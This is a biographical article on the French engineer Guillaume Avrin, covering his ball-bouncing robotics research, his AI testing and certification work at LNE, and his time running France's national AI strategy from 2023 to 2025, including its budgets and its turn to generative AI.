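# Guillaume Avrin: from AI testing at LNE to French national AI coordinator

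## Education, doctoral research and the institutions he worked for

Guillaume Avrin is a French engineer and roboticist who moved from laboratory research into AI testing. He headed the artificial intelligence work at the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's public laboratory for measurement, testing and certification, until January 2023, when he became national AI coordinator, the official who coordinates AI policy across French ministries. He held that post until June 2025. In July 2025 the Paris start-up Arlequin AI announced that he was joining as a senior executive. The dates for the last two posts come from *Guillaume Avrin steps down as National AI Coordinator and joins Arlequin AI*, published by the French AI news site ActuIA on 11 July 2025.

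Some online biographies of Avrin are out of date. The OECD's profile page, *Guillaume Avrin*, still lists him as head of LNE's AI evaluation department, which he left almost four years ago.

### Degrees and doctorate

Avrin has engineering degrees from CentraleSupélec and Arts et Métiers, two selective French engineering schools, and a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience. The French government (2023) listed all three when it announced his appointment as coordinator on 26 January 2023. It did not give the thesis title, year, university or supervisors.

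Avrin gives two affiliations on a 2017 conference paper: L2S, a control engineering laboratory shared by CentraleSupélec, the national research agency CNRS and Université Paris-Sud, and CIAMS, a laboratory for human movement and sport at the universities of Paris-Sud and Orléans. This combination fits a doctorate in "robotics and neuroscience". The thesis probably came out of this collaboration, and some or all of his three co-authors probably supervised it, but neither the announcement nor his early papers confirm this.

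The co-authors were Maria Makarov, Pedro Rodriguez-Ayerbe and Isabelle Siegler. L2S lists Makarov as an associate professor at CentraleSupélec since 2015, whose interests include human motor control and robot control. Rodriguez-Ayerbe is a professor there. Siegler, at CIAMS, had already spent years studying how people bounce balls, which became the subject of the research.

### Bouncing a ball with a paddle

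In the ball-bouncing task, a person or robot repeatedly hits a ball upwards with a paddle so that it reaches a target height each time. Most people learn this quickly, but Avrin, Makarov and colleagues (2017) called it "still excessively hard to manage for robots" in *Dynamic Stability of Repeated Agent-Environment Interactions During the Hybrid Ball-bouncing Task*. They presented the paper at a control and robotics conference in Madrid in July 2017.

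The task is hard because two kinds of motion alternate. While the ball is in the air, only gravity acts on it and its path is smooth. When the paddle strikes, the ball's speed changes almost instantly. Engineers call such a system hybrid. The player can influence the ball only briefly, once per cycle, and has to prepare the arm movement well in advance.

The impact follows a simple rule. Counting upward speeds as positive, the ball's speed after contact is

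v(after) = −α · v(before) + (1 + α) · v(paddle)

where α, the restitution coefficient, is the share of its speed that the ball would keep if it bounced off a paddle held still. The rule assumes that the ball is very light compared with the paddle.

A textbook illustration, which is not an experiment from the paper, gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose the ball rises to a height h above the point of contact every time. It must leave the paddle at √(2gh), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and it comes back down at the same speed. Putting both into the impact rule and solving for the paddle gives

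v(paddle) = √(2gh) · (1 − α) / (1 + α)

For h = 0.5 m and α = 0.5, the ball leaves at 3.13 m/s and the paddle must be moving at about 1.04 m/s when they meet. With a much bouncier ball, α = 0.9, about 0.16 m/s is enough, because the paddle only has to replace the energy lost in the collision.

The formula gives the speed a player needs but not how a player finds it, or recovers after a bad hit. For that Avrin and colleagues took two habits that Siegler had identified in earlier experiments. People match the timing of the paddle to the ball, so that one full swing takes as long as one full flight. They also correct for height: when the ball peaks below the target they hit harder next time, in proportion to the shortfall. The 2017 model puts that correction into the size of the swing:

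change in swing = λ × (target height − height reached)

With λ = 0.09, a value the team often used, a ball that peaks 10 cm too low makes the next swing 9 mm larger. Both habits depend on watching the ball, which is why the paper calls the work a model of visual control. The team had the paddle move as a sine wave for a biological reason. Vertebrates have networks in the spinal cord, called central pattern generators, that produce the basic rhythm of walking and breathing, and the usual models of these networks have a roughly sinusoidal output.

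### What the analysis found about stability

The team then asked whether a player with only these habits would settle into steady bouncing. Simulating every flight and swing is slow, so they looked at the system only at the moments of impact. Three numbers describe each impact: the size of the swing, the speed of the ball as it leaves, and the phase, which is the point in the paddle's cycle where contact happens. A Poincaré map is the rule for calculating these numbers from those of the previous impact. In steady bouncing, the numbers are the same at every impact. The bouncing is stable if slight disturbances to them shrink. When a disturbance is small, each bounce multiplies each independent kind of error by a fixed factor, called an eigenvalue. The error dies out if the factor's magnitude is less than 1.

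For one typical setting (λ = 0.09, α = 0.48, contact a little after the middle of the upward swing), the factors for swing and speed were −0.06 and 0.61. The slower-decaying error shrinks by nearly 40% with each bounce, so less than a tenth of it is left after five. Bouncing stayed stable at every phase as long as λ was below about 0.4. Above that, the player can overcorrect, so that a bounce that is too low leads to one that is too high by a larger amount. With a dead ball (α around 0.1) the model settles directly, but with a lively one (α around 0.9) it swings above and below the steady state before settling.

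The factor for phase was exactly 1, so an error in phase neither shrinks nor grows, and the model can keep a steady bounce at any phase within a range. A factor of exactly 1 also means that the linear analysis cannot settle whether the full nonlinear system is stable. Avrin and colleagues therefore relied on simulations, which suggested that it is, and on a simplified map that treats the paddle's travel as small compared with the height of the bounce. In the simulations, the phase drifted by less than 10% from its starting value over the range of phases that people mostly use, so the simplification looks reasonable there.

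They also compared the human-like rule with a standard engineering controller, the linear quadratic regulator, which minimises a weighted sum of error and effort. The two behave almost identically near the steady state, but this is limited evidence of similarity because the team chose the regulator's weights to reproduce the human-like factors. The regulator must be given in advance the swing and ball speed at which the system will settle, which change with gravity and target height, while the human-like rule needs only the target and the height the ball reached. But the regulator recovered from a wider range of bad starts, at least until the team barred the human-like model from producing negative swings.

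### Do people aim for the easy spot?

*Bouncing between model and data*, a summary of an earlier series of studies, describes a way to bounce a ball with hardly any correction. A paddle that repeats the same motion can absorb small disturbances if it hits the ball while still rising but already slowing down. A ball that went slightly too high comes back slightly late, meets a slower paddle and gets a weaker hit. Researchers call this passive stability. Sternad, Duarte and colleagues (2001), in *Bouncing a ball*, tested whether people exploit it, predicting that their bounces would vary least when the paddle's acceleration at impact was between −4 and −1 m/s². Later work, including Avrin's, takes it as established that people tend to hit the ball in the passively stable zone.

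Nothing in the 2017 model pushes people into the stable zone, because every phase is as good as any other. The team considered two explanations. The first was that people might aim for a particular phase. Adding such a rule to the model left the limit on λ unchanged and required the player to know the right phase beforehand. The second was that people might occasionally stop adjusting their timing and let the physics carry them into the zone. To test this, the team let a simulated player bounce normally for 15 impacts, then switched off the timing rule and slightly disturbed the paddle's rhythm. In the two runs shown, the phase drifted into the stable zone. From other starting points it can run away instead, and the player would have to start adjusting again.

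Avrin and colleagues preferred the second explanation, arguing that aiming for a phase brings no extra stability to justify the effort. This is the weakest step in the paper. Aiming for a phase did bring the troublesome factor below 1 and replaced a continuum of steady states with a single one, which looks like a kind of extra stability. Also, two simulated runs can show that drifting is possible, but they can't establish that people do it.

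The group also studied the wider question of how vision guides the paddle. In *Model of rhythmic ball bouncing using a visually controlled neural oscillator*, Rodriguez-Ayerbe, Makarov and colleagues (2017) replaced the plain sine wave with a Matsuoka oscillator, a mathematical model of neurons that inhibit one another in turn, and steered it with visual feedback. After disturbances, the model accurately reproduced the adjustments recorded in people doing the same task, without planning movements or internally simulating the ball.

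*The self-organization of ball bouncing* (Avrin, Siegler and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants moved a real paddle to hit a virtual ball, which let the experimenters change gravity. A model in which sight of the ball continuously influences the paddle reproduced what people did, but the models the team tested in which vision acts only intermittently did not. The continuous model also accounts for the drift into the passively stable zone, without an internal clock.

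This somewhat weakens the 2017 explanation. The 2017 rules update the paddle once per bounce, which is closer to intermittent vision, and they work only if we assume that the player occasionally stops adjusting. With continuous vision, that assumption seems unnecessary. The 2018 version probably describes people better, since the team checked it against human behaviour, but the 2017 map is easier to analyse.

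### What robots might gain

The 2017 paper describes a quick way to screen control rules for robots, though the work itself involved no robot. Engineers work out how a rule maps each impact to the next and reject the rule if that map is unstable, without simulating the continuous motion between impacts. The same calculation shows how strong the corrections can safely be, as with the limit of 0.4 on λ. Avrin and colleagues expected the method to work for other tasks in which a robot repeatedly touches its surroundings. They also thought the human-like rule itself was promising because it depends less on an accurate model of the world than standard controllers do.

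The 2017 analysis simplifies the arm by assuming that low-level controllers cancel out its mechanics perfectly, so that the paddle moves exactly as the rule specifies. The same four researchers later included the dynamics of the arm and the nervous system. Avrin's co-authors have continued this work without him. The publications on L2S's *Pedro Rodriguez-Ayerbe* page include a 2024 study of how stiff people hold their arms while bouncing a ball and a 2025 study on estimating the arm's resistance to motion from muscle signals.

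Avrin himself had moved from studying ball bouncing to evaluating robots. His bibliography on the CSAuthors database lists papers on ball bouncing from 2016 to 2018, a benchmark of the walking humanoid robot HRP-2 in 2018, and papers on how to evaluate weeding robots (2021) and robots that work alongside people (2023).

### The institutions

Avrin went on to work on evaluation at LNE, a public body. The government later placed him as national AI coordinator in the Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's directorate for business, reporting to its director general.

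His task there was the national AI strategy, which President Emmanuel Macron launched at the end of March 2018. The first phase had a budget of €1.5 billion and concentrated on research capacity. The second began on 8 November 2021 with €2.2 billion, and its priorities included training and recruiting talent. Its money comes under France 2030, the state's €54 billion investment plan. When the government announced Avrin's appointment, it also wanted the strategy to cover the later stages of a technology's life, from certification to sale and use across the economy. Someone from LNE would be familiar with certification, in which an independent body formally states that a product or process meets published requirements.

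LNE's older business is metrology, the science of measurement, which includes working out how far to trust a measured value. LNE coordinates research programmes across France's national metrology laboratories. Its *Thèses de doctorat en sciences soutenues en 2015*, a list of doctorates from those programmes, opens with Fabien Lafont's thesis on the quantum Hall effect in graphene. In that effect, electrical resistance takes fixed values set by constants of nature, so a laboratory can use it as a standard for measuring an ordinary resistor and state how large the error might be.

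An AI system has no such standard, and its score can change with the choice of test cases. According to his speaker biography for the OECD's *International Conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*, Avrin's job at LNE is to define protocols, metrics and test environments for intelligent systems, including databases, simulators and physical test benches, and to bring international working groups towards a shared metrology for the field.

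## Leading AI evaluation at LNE, until January 2023

Avrin probably joined LNE between July 2017, when he was still presenting research from his university laboratories, and June 2018. *Le Challenge ROSE* (Jacquet, Avrin and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides for a conference in Montpellier on 26 June 2018, lists him under LNE. He was head of the AI evaluation department by 23 November 2020, when *Review of Challenge Initiatives* (Avrin, 2020) gave that as his title.

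LNE was testing AI before Avrin joined. He told ActuIA in March 2021 that the work began in 2008 at the prompting of public authorities concerned about national sovereignty. AI became a top priority for the laboratory only about three years before the interview, around the time he arrived. By the time of the interview, LNE had carried out more than 950 evaluations of systems for language (translation, transcription, speaker recognition), images and robotics. It had some fifteen engineers and PhDs specialising in AI and planned eventually to double that number. Its partners and customers included the interior and armed forces ministries, Thales, Airbus and Facebook.

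When the French government appointed Avrin coordinator, it described him as the first French expert in AI qualified by Cofrac. Cofrac is the national accreditation body, which checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent and relies on technical experts to judge specialised fields. The qualification therefore concerns judging the people who test AI, not certifying AI systems or ranking researchers.

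### His testing method

Avrin said in the interview that people judge a conventional machine on a job fixed at the design stage, whereas an AI system is valuable because it adapts to varying conditions. A tester therefore has to describe the conditions as carefully as the performance. He called this a "soft" metrology, which focuses more on robustness than on raw performance.

The tester first writes down what the system is for, the conditions in which it should work and the "contraindications", meaning the conditions in which nobody should use it. The tester then lists the influencing factors, such as weather, brightness and temperature, that could change the result.

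The tester then checks the test data for completeness and realism. The coverage rate, the share of relevant operating conditions that the data include, measures completeness. Realism is harder to check. The tester looks for wrong labels, and can have several people label the same items to measure how often they agree. The tester also checks whether odd values are errors or real events that should stay in, and whether the cameras and processing software behind the test data match those on the system people will use. Where the data have gaps, testers can add artificial rain, snow or sensor noise, rotate images, or have a neural network generate difficult cases. This raises coverage but may make the data less realistic.

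Avrin wanted test data kept physically and logically separate from training data, so that developers could not train their systems on it. For common things like road signs or animals, he proposed reference databases built independently of developers. For rare diseases, the developer may be the only one with any data, in which case the evaluator has to use cases the developer held back from training and alter them to make memorised answers less useful. This seems much weaker, because any bias in how the developer collected the data carries over into the test.

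The system runs only at this stage. In a black-box test, the evaluator feeds it chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the right answers, without looking inside. Repeating the test while varying the influencing factors measures robustness, or how well the system keeps performing when conditions change.

### A coverage calculation

Avrin gave no formula for coverage in the interview, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose a weeding robot must handle 2 crops, 4 weed species, 3 kinds of light and 2 states of soil. That makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations. If none of the test images show low evening sun, 16 combinations are missing and

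coverage rate = 32 / 48 ≈ 67%

If farmers run the robot in low sun only 10% of the time, coverage weighted by use is higher, at 90%. But a coverage rate is only as reliable as the list of factors used to calculate it. Suppose someone points out that the plants' growth stage also matters and adds three stages to the list, which makes 144 combinations. If every image shows seedlings, coverage drops to 32/144, or 22%, even though the images haven't changed.

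One image per combination isn't enough either. By a standard rule of thumb, a system that makes no mistakes in n independent tests could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 images with no mistakes, the error rate could still be about 3%, and testing 100 images for each combination would take 14,400 images.

Avrin said that the sampling has to be fine enough "to guarantee the absence of aberrant reactions". He also said that AI systems often behave in non-convex and non-linear ways, so good results under two conditions do not ensure good results under conditions between them. Given that behavior, I think sampling can make aberrant reactions unlikely but can't guarantee their absence.

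### ROSE: the method in a field

The best documented application of the method is ROSE, a competition for weeding robots. Three French ministries and the national research agency launched it in 2017 as part of a plan to halve pesticide use. Four consortia shared a budget of €4 million over four years. LNE and the agricultural research institute now called INRAE tested the consortia's robots on a four-hectare field at Montoldre, in central France.

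Regnier, Avrin and colleagues (2021), in *Validation de méthodologies d'évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes*, describe the design. The robots had to weed a strip 10 cm wide along the crop row, where weeds grow right beside the plants a farmer wants to keep. The organisers sowed maize and beans with four weed species, at 27 weed seeds per metre of row, and ran three tests:

- **Detection.** The robots photographed the same rows in random order and in quick succession, so that light and weather differed as little as possible. Their software marked the plants it found, and human experts then labelled a random sample of 250 images for comparison.
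- **Weeding.** Staff put a yellow disc at the foot of each weed and a blue one at the foot of each crop plant. A robot with poor plant recognition could still show how well its tool worked.
- **The whole job.** The organisers removed this help, and the robot had to find the weeds, decide what to do and destroy them.

Two people counted the plants independently, and a third stepped in if their counts differed by more than 10%. For detection, the score was

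error rate = (2 × confusions + false alarms + missed plants) / plants present

In an invented example, a robot looks at 200 plants, mistakes a weed for a crop or a crop for a weed 5 times, reports 12 plants that aren't there and misses 18 that are. Its score is (10 + 12 + 18) / 200 = 20%. A confusion presumably counts double because it amounts to missing one plant and inventing another. The formula gives equal weight to sparing a weed and mistaking a crop for a weed, although no farmer would consider them equally bad. The organisers partly addressed this by also reporting results for weeds and crops separately.

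Field conditions were harder to control than the scoring. The organisers measured weather, light and soil daily, but the pandemic delayed the 2020 campaign from May and June to October. Regnier and colleagues acknowledged that the different climate made the results harder to interpret, which matters because campaigns are repeated to see whether the robots have improved.

BipBip, a mechanical weeding project, won the challenge. The announcement on *Challenge Rose-BipBip*, a page by LaBRI, a laboratory in the winning team, gives no scores, so it doesn't show how close the robot's results came to those on the plot that the organisers weeded with chemicals.

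Researchers have continued to use the images since the competition ended. *CropCraft* (2025) used 1,000 images from ROSE and its successor, ACRE, to check plant-recognition models trained on synthetic images. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026) includes the ACRE data among its seven test sets.

### METRICS: four competitions, one protocol

ACRE was one of four competitions in METRICS, an EU-funded project that Avrin coordinated and that had 17 partners from eight countries. Robot competitions were already common, but each had its own rules, which made results hard to compare. METRICS gave its four competitions the same framework. The team numbers below come from *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project's final summary in CORDIS, the EU's research database.

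| Competition | Robots | Teams in the two official campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| HEART-MET | Assistive robots for healthcare | 22 in total |
| RAMI | Flying and underwater inspection robots | 13, then 23 |
| ACRE | Weeding robots | 10, then 11 |
| ADAPT | Robots that assemble parts with people | 7, then 8 |

The framework separates tests of single functions from tests of whole tasks. Avrin's 2020 slides use the example of a robot that fetches a glass of water. Testers can check separately whether it understands the order, detects obstacles and grips the glass, and then whether it brings the water. A robot can pass all the single-function tests and still fail the task because its functions work badly together.

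Each campaign also had a physical part and a "cascade" part. Robots competed in the field, and the organisers turned the data collected there into tests that other teams could take remotely. Cascade tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they can't capture everything, because a robot's movements change what it sees next and a recording can't reproduce that.

METRICS tested more than 50 robots and involved more than 100 teams, although the pandemic disrupted its trial campaigns. It finished in December 2023, after Avrin had left, and LNE's research report for that year lists Virginie Barbosa as coordinator. The CORDIS summary mostly counts participants and publications and contains no error rates, so it is poor evidence on whether the robots improved. The project's shared method and four evaluation plans are probably more useful. LNE also sent proposals based on the project to the European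 standards committee for AI.

### LEIA: between simulation and reality

Avrin presented LEIA, LNE's AI evaluation laboratory, as a response to the trade-off between field tests and simulation. Field tests can cover only a limited number of situations, and some are too dangerous to stage. Simulation can produce thousands of situations, including near-accidents, but it simplifies the world.

LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2021* divides LEIA into three parts: LEIA 1 for digital simulation, LEIA 2 for a mix of simulation and physical tests, and LEIA 3 for physical tests. In LEIA 2, projectors show a simulated street or apartment on a cylindrical screen, 6 m across and 4.2 m high, that surrounds a real robot or smart camera. Software changes the light, weather and passers-by, and adjusts the scene as the robot's wheels or legs move.

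The state contributed €390,000. *Une plateforme inédite pour l'évaluation de l'intelligence artificielle*, in Contrôles Essais Mesures, gave the total investment as €785,000 and the planned opening as the first half of 2022. The facility opened about two years late. DirectIndustry (2024) reported on it in May 2024, by which time it was called LEIA Immersion.

### Can a black box be trusted?

ActuIA asked Avrin whether deep learning could be trustworthy when people cannot readily interpret its internal workings. He thought it could, provided the tests were good enough. Laboratories routinely measure a material's hardness by experiment when they cannot calculate it from its chemistry. People are black boxes too. We recognise a face without being able to list the features we relied on, and we license drivers by watching them drive.

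The driving test works both for and against Avrin's argument, as he partly acknowledged. A person passes in about thirty minutes, while an autonomous vehicle has to cover several thousand kilometres before approval. He concluded that the real problem is deciding how big the test should be. But the short human test works because examiners already know a lot about people, for instance that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. They can't assume that about a neural network, and looking inside the system might provide some of the missing assurance.

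He also conceded that testers had no reference system or tools to measure objectively whether an AI system's decisions were explainable or ethical. His case for trusting black boxes was therefore much stronger for performance and robustness than for the other qualities people wanted from "trusted AI".

Avrin distinguished between two kinds of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a system. Some correspond to rare situations that could really occur, and training on disturbed or artificially varied data makes a system more robust to them. Others come from malicious attackers, and he considered protection against those mainly a job for cybersecurity. This division of labour is sensible for a testing laboratory, but the line is blurry because an attacker can also stage a realistic rare situation. Avrin said that, as of early 2021, LNE had seen no real improvement against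 adversarial attacks as a whole, though this may not apply to current systems.

### Certifying the process

Asked whether certification should be compulsory, even for something like recruitment software, Avrin defended a voluntary scheme as a first step. He said it would give buyers objective criteria for choosing between products and give certified companies a competitive advantage. He argued that supply had driven the AI market so far, and that certification would bring it closer to demand. Companies had to achieve specified results but could choose how, so that the requirements would not slow innovation. He expected the cost to be "quite reasonable", without giving a figure.

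LNE wrote the standard with a working group of about fifteen companies, including Michelin, Orange and Thales, and held a public consultation that closed on 21 May 2021. It covers four processes: design, development, evaluation and maintenance once the system is in use. Auditors return after 12 and 24 months, and the certificate comes up for renewal after three years.

Avrin's colleague Agnes Delaborde described the certification scheme in a presentation as "Not meant to certify the AI product itself" (Delaborde, 2023). An auditor checks, for example, that a company has a proper protocol for evaluating its system. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for the system, so a buyer still needs test results. Avrin therefore overstated what certification does when he described it in the interview as "attesting to the reliability of the AI systems developed".

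The evidence that certification gives companies a business advantage is weak. According to ActuIA, the first company to obtain the certificate was the start-up Axionable, which had belonged to the working group that wrote the requirements. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* quotes the construction group Colas saying that certification reassured potential customers, but this is a testimonial on a sales page. On the same page, Crédit Agricole calls certification an essential step in preparing for the AI Act, the EU's AI law, so at least for that client, part of the voluntary certificate's value comes from legal requirements.

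### Standards and the link with NIST

Avrin also worked on the standards that such rules rely on. In 2021 he listed several committees that LNE took part in, including the French AI committee at Afnor, a French committee on industrial robotics and the international AI committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The international committee was then drafting a standard on data quality, which the realism checks in his method also address.

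His most senior role was at CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint committee that drafts European AI standards. The OECD's speaker biography for its 2022 conference lists him as head of the French delegation.

ActuIA's profile credits him with setting up a partnership outside Europe with other national metrology institutes, notably NIST, the US standards institute, to work towards a common metrology for AI. NIST was a natural partner because it had already developed standard tests for rescue robots through competitions, work that Regnier and colleagues cite as a model for ROSE. The profile doesn't mention any results from the partnership.

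### LNE's AI testing since 2021

Delaborde now heads the department. She has a team of fifteen according to her OECD profile, *Agnes Delaborde*, so the doubling Avrin expected had apparently not happened when the profile was written. The volume of work has still grown. LNE (2025) counted more than 1,500 evaluations by February 2025, when it had just joined INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. LNE still offers the process certification, which AgrifoodTEF's *Certification of AI processes by LNE* now presents as anticipating the AI Act's requirements.

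LNE has also had to look beyond the systems Avrin described in 2021. DirectIndustry reported in 2024 that it planned to add modules for evaluating generative AI to LEIA Immersion. Avrin's method is harder to apply to generative AI. A weeding robot faces a long but finite list of conditions, whereas users can ask a general-purpose chatbot almost anything, so it is unclear what total a coverage rate would be measured against.

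## Running the national AI strategy, January 2023 to June 2025

Avrin became France's national AI coordinator on 26 January 2023, moving from testing AI systems to coordinating public funding for them. The government's announcement came from Sylvie Retailleau, the minister for higher education and research; Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister delegate for digital affairs; and Bruno Bonnell, who ran France 2030 as secretary general for investment. The previous coordinator, Renaud Vedel, had left in July 2022 to become Barrot's chief of staff. According to ActuIA, the economy ministry advertised the post as vacant from 1 October, so it probably had no permanent holder for almost four months.

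In 2018, the first coordinator worked in the prime minister's services. The government moved the post to the DGE in March 2020 because the strategy's industrial side had become more important. Avrin therefore had to coordinate other ministries while working inside one himself.

### What the coordinator could decide

According to ActuIA's summary of the job notice, the coordinator drafts the strategy, follows its 25 measures through to completion, advises on proposed rules such as the AI Act, and represents France abroad. Avrin had one deputy and some interns.

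His power over money was more limited. The Cour des comptes (2025), in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, traced how a project got its funding. The Cour is France's national audit court, and it published this audit five months after Avrin left. The route had up to five steps:

1. Avrin chaired two monthly committees that prepared projects and monitored them.
2. A ministerial committee for digital spending approved the projects.
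3. The investment secretariat signed the formal decision.
4. Above €15 million, the heads of the ministries' central directorates and the prime minister also had to agree, which took several months.
5. The research funding agency ANR or the public investment bank Bpifrance usually ran the call for projects and paid the winners.

The €15 million threshold mattered because 13 of the 19 schemes in phase two had larger budgets, and those 13 held about 96% of the money. However, a large scheme can consist of several smaller decisions.

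Inria, the national computer science institute, coordinated the research side of the strategy and, from April 2024, higher education. The interministerial digital directorate, Dinum, led work on AI inside the administration. Avrin could propose, persuade and shift priorities, but he couldn't spend money or give orders to a ministry.

### Two phases and their money

The strategy grew out of a report that the mathematician Cédric Villani delivered in March 2018. The government committed just under €1.3 billion of the €1.5 billion planned for phase one, which ran from 2018 to 2022, according to the Cour des comptes. Research received €588 million, defence €366 million, public administration and data €204 million, and business €114 million. Higher education received none of the €128 million planned for it.

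Most phase two schemes started only in 2023 or later, and the official theme became spreading AI through the economy. But about 65% of the budget went to research and higher education, 21% to embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI, 13% to generative AI and 1% to helping businesses adopt AI. Embedded AI runs inside a machine such as a car or a production line, and frugal AI uses little energy and data.

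Avrin himself gave two different figures for phase two. He told a Paris city council hearing on 28 May 2024 that he had a budget of €2 billion, according to the transcript published by the Ville de Paris, *L'IA et l'information* (2024). In *After ChatGPT* (2024), his review of the strategy dated 7 December, he put it at €1 billion. When he changed jobs in July 2025, ActuIA credited him with mobilising over €1.5 billion in public investment.

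The court's audit explains most of the spread in the budget figures. In 2021 the government announced a total of €2.1 billion, of which the state would pay €1.5 billion, but it later cut the state's share by about a third. The audit also separates money the state has programmed (set aside), committed (formally promised) and paid.

| Phase two amount | Source | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
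| €2.2 billion | French government, January 2023 | State money plus other funding, as first announced |
| €2 billion | Avrin at the Ville de Paris hearing, May 2024 | The same total, rounded |
| Over €1.5 billion | ActuIA, July 2025 | The state's share, as first announced |
| €1 billion | Avrin, December 2024 | The state's share after the cuts |
| €1,055 million | Cour des comptes, November 2025 | Money programmed |
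| €830 million | Cour des comptes, November 2025 | Money committed by 30 June 2025 |
| €289 million | Cour des comptes, November 2025 | Money paid by 30 June 2025 |

The 2023 announcement misleadingly placed the whole €2.2 billion within France 2030. The "over €1.5 billion" figure is also generous to Avrin, because the state had paid out less than a fifth of that by the month he left.

Totals for the whole strategy vary less. The Sénat puts the cost at €2.4 billion, and the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) puts the investment since 2018 at over €2.5 billion. Avrin told the Paris hearing that the two phases came to "perhaps" €6 billion at most, and compared this with the 10 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI. None of the published totals is close to €6 billion. The gap with Microsoft's investment was therefore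 much larger than he suggested, which strengthens his point that France couldn't compete alone and needed European money.

His €1.85 billion figure for phase one is also hard to match. He may have included co-financing, but the court found that officials had never rigorously tracked phase one and struggled to reconstruct its accounts.

### The turn to generative AI

The plan Avrin inherited dated from 2021 and had no budget line for generative AI. In his review, Avrin wrote that at the start of 2023 France had only one company building general-purpose generative models, LightOn. Moving money to a new generative AI programme was the priority for the first half of that year.

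The programme eventually had €136 million. The largest part, €58 million, was for "digital commons", shared resources such as open models that other developers can build on. Another €40 million paid for an extension of Jean Zay, the public supercomputer near Paris. The new priority and general budget pressure led to cuts elsewhere. Funding for university AI clusters fell from €450 million over seven years to €360 million over five.

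The Cour des comptes judged this turn a success and praised the national coordination for reacting quickly. The best evidence of Avrin's personal contribution is the court's finding that he had met the main founders, often before they had created their companies or decided to build them in France. By the end of 2024 he could list more than a dozen French players, including Mistral for text, Photoroom for images and Kyutai for voice. The court counted about ten.

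Public money can't explain much of that growth. The call for digital commons drew 53 proposals asking for over €250 million, but by mid-2025 the state had paid out only €9 million of the €58 million. Avrin gave a different explanation at the Ville de Paris hearing. He said Mistral's founders had worked for American companies and had been among about fifty people in the world with daily access to supercomputers for training models by trial and error. The strategy probably helped persuade founders to build in France, but they had learned to train large models elsewhere.

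The court counted over 1,000 French AI start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, but Avrin was in office for only part of that period. He reported that fundraising had doubled to €3.2 billion in 2023, while the court put it at nearly €2 billion for 2024. If the two figures are comparable, investment fell by more than a third in a year.

### Training and the gender gap

Avrin told the Paris hearing that the strategy devoted €500 million to training. He called this the largest share of any national budget in the world but gave no comparison. He wanted both specialists and "X + AI" graduates, such as lawyers or maintenance managers who understand AI as well as their own trade.

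Avrin gave a target of 100,000 people trained by 2030, including 20,000 in continuing education. This probably comes from the target for the nine university clusters, which, according to the Cour des comptes, are supposed to train 101,600 people a year by 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. The funding agency planned to measure the first results in 2026. The court found little progress outside specialist AI courses. It found that "X + AI" courses were a small minority that nobody tracked closely, and that there was no strategic thinking about continuing education.

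Avrin acknowledged that the strategy had fewer resources for pupils who hadn't yet taken the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school, and he thought the gender gap in computing began at that stage. He said that girls made up only 2% of pupils in NSI, the secondary school computer science option, and that there was a limit to how much universities could correct this later. He gave no source for the 2%, and he may have confused the share of NSI pupils who are girls with the share of girls who choose NSI. The court supported his broader point, confirming that the strategy's France 2030 money did not cover schools.

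### Getting businesses to use AI

At the hearing, Avrin began his economic argument with France's trade deficit. He said that American and Chinese companies already dominated consumer services but were weaker in selling AI to other businesses, and that France and Europe had a dense industrial base that produced large amounts of data. He called regaining competitiveness a race against the clock and warned that, without it, France might not exist in fifty years or might have a very different standard of living.

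Avrin thought technology alone would not be enough, because no autonomous car would drive on French roads unless an insurer would cover it, and judges and lawyers would need training to handle disputes about AI.

The budget didn't match this ambition. The strategy's only scheme to help businesses adopt AI, IA Booster, paid part of the cost of advice for small and medium-sized companies. Its budget fell from €25 million to €10 million in 2023, during Avrin's first year. About 700 companies began assessing how they could use AI, and about 120 went on to plan a specific project. The state preferred to invest in AI start-ups, expecting their products to reach far more businesses. The coordinator's office told the Cour des comptes that IA Booster had limited impact and could not scale up.

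That may be right about IA Booster, but it doesn't explain why nothing larger replaced it. The court concluded that the expected acceleration of AI in the economy had not happened. It also cited a Microsoft study that ranked France among the top five countries for how widely AI is used, and suggested that this was partly due to informal channels. Little of that use can therefore be credited to the strategy.

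Avrin and the court largely agreed on public procurement. He said that the United States used government contracts to help its own companies grow, and that France and Europe should do the same, although saying so was almost taboo. He also doubted that the administration should rely only on open-source models it ran itself. The court later found that the state had hardly used procurement to spread AI, and that Dinum's preference for in-house tools risked giving officials worse products than they could have bought.

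### Computing power and American money

Avrin thought France had the best generative AI talent in the world but too little computing power to keep it. He told the Ville de Paris hearing that Stanislas Polu, a founder of the start-up Dust, once had as much computing power to himself at OpenAI as the entire Jean Zay supercomputer. He proposed investing heavily in public supercomputers, open to students as well as companies.

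The extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer more than tripled its capacity, from 37 to 126 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a million billion calculations per second). The state had paid nearly all of the €40 million by mid-2025, an exception in a strategy whose spending was mostly slow. Even so, the Cour des comptes put demand at more than five times the available supply. A much larger machine, Alice Recoque, was due by the end of 2026. Avrin listed it among the strategy's achievements, but its funding comes from the government's separate cloud strategy and from EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme.

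Avrin was relaxed about American investment in French start-ups. He said the press had badly misreported Microsoft's deal with Mistral, which was not exclusive and gave Microsoft no seat on the board. He also argued that much of the American money went back to the United States to pay for computing, so France lost nothing. This argument leaves out the shares investors receive in return. He did worry about foreign takeovers, and wanted start-ups to raise money from other sources too, including sovereign funds in the Gulf and Singapore.

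Avrin proposed keeping French cultural archives on a public supercomputer and letting companies such as Mistral pay to train models there, with the money going to the authors. The state would know which models had used which works, and Google wouldn't be able to just download the collection.

### Risks and regulation

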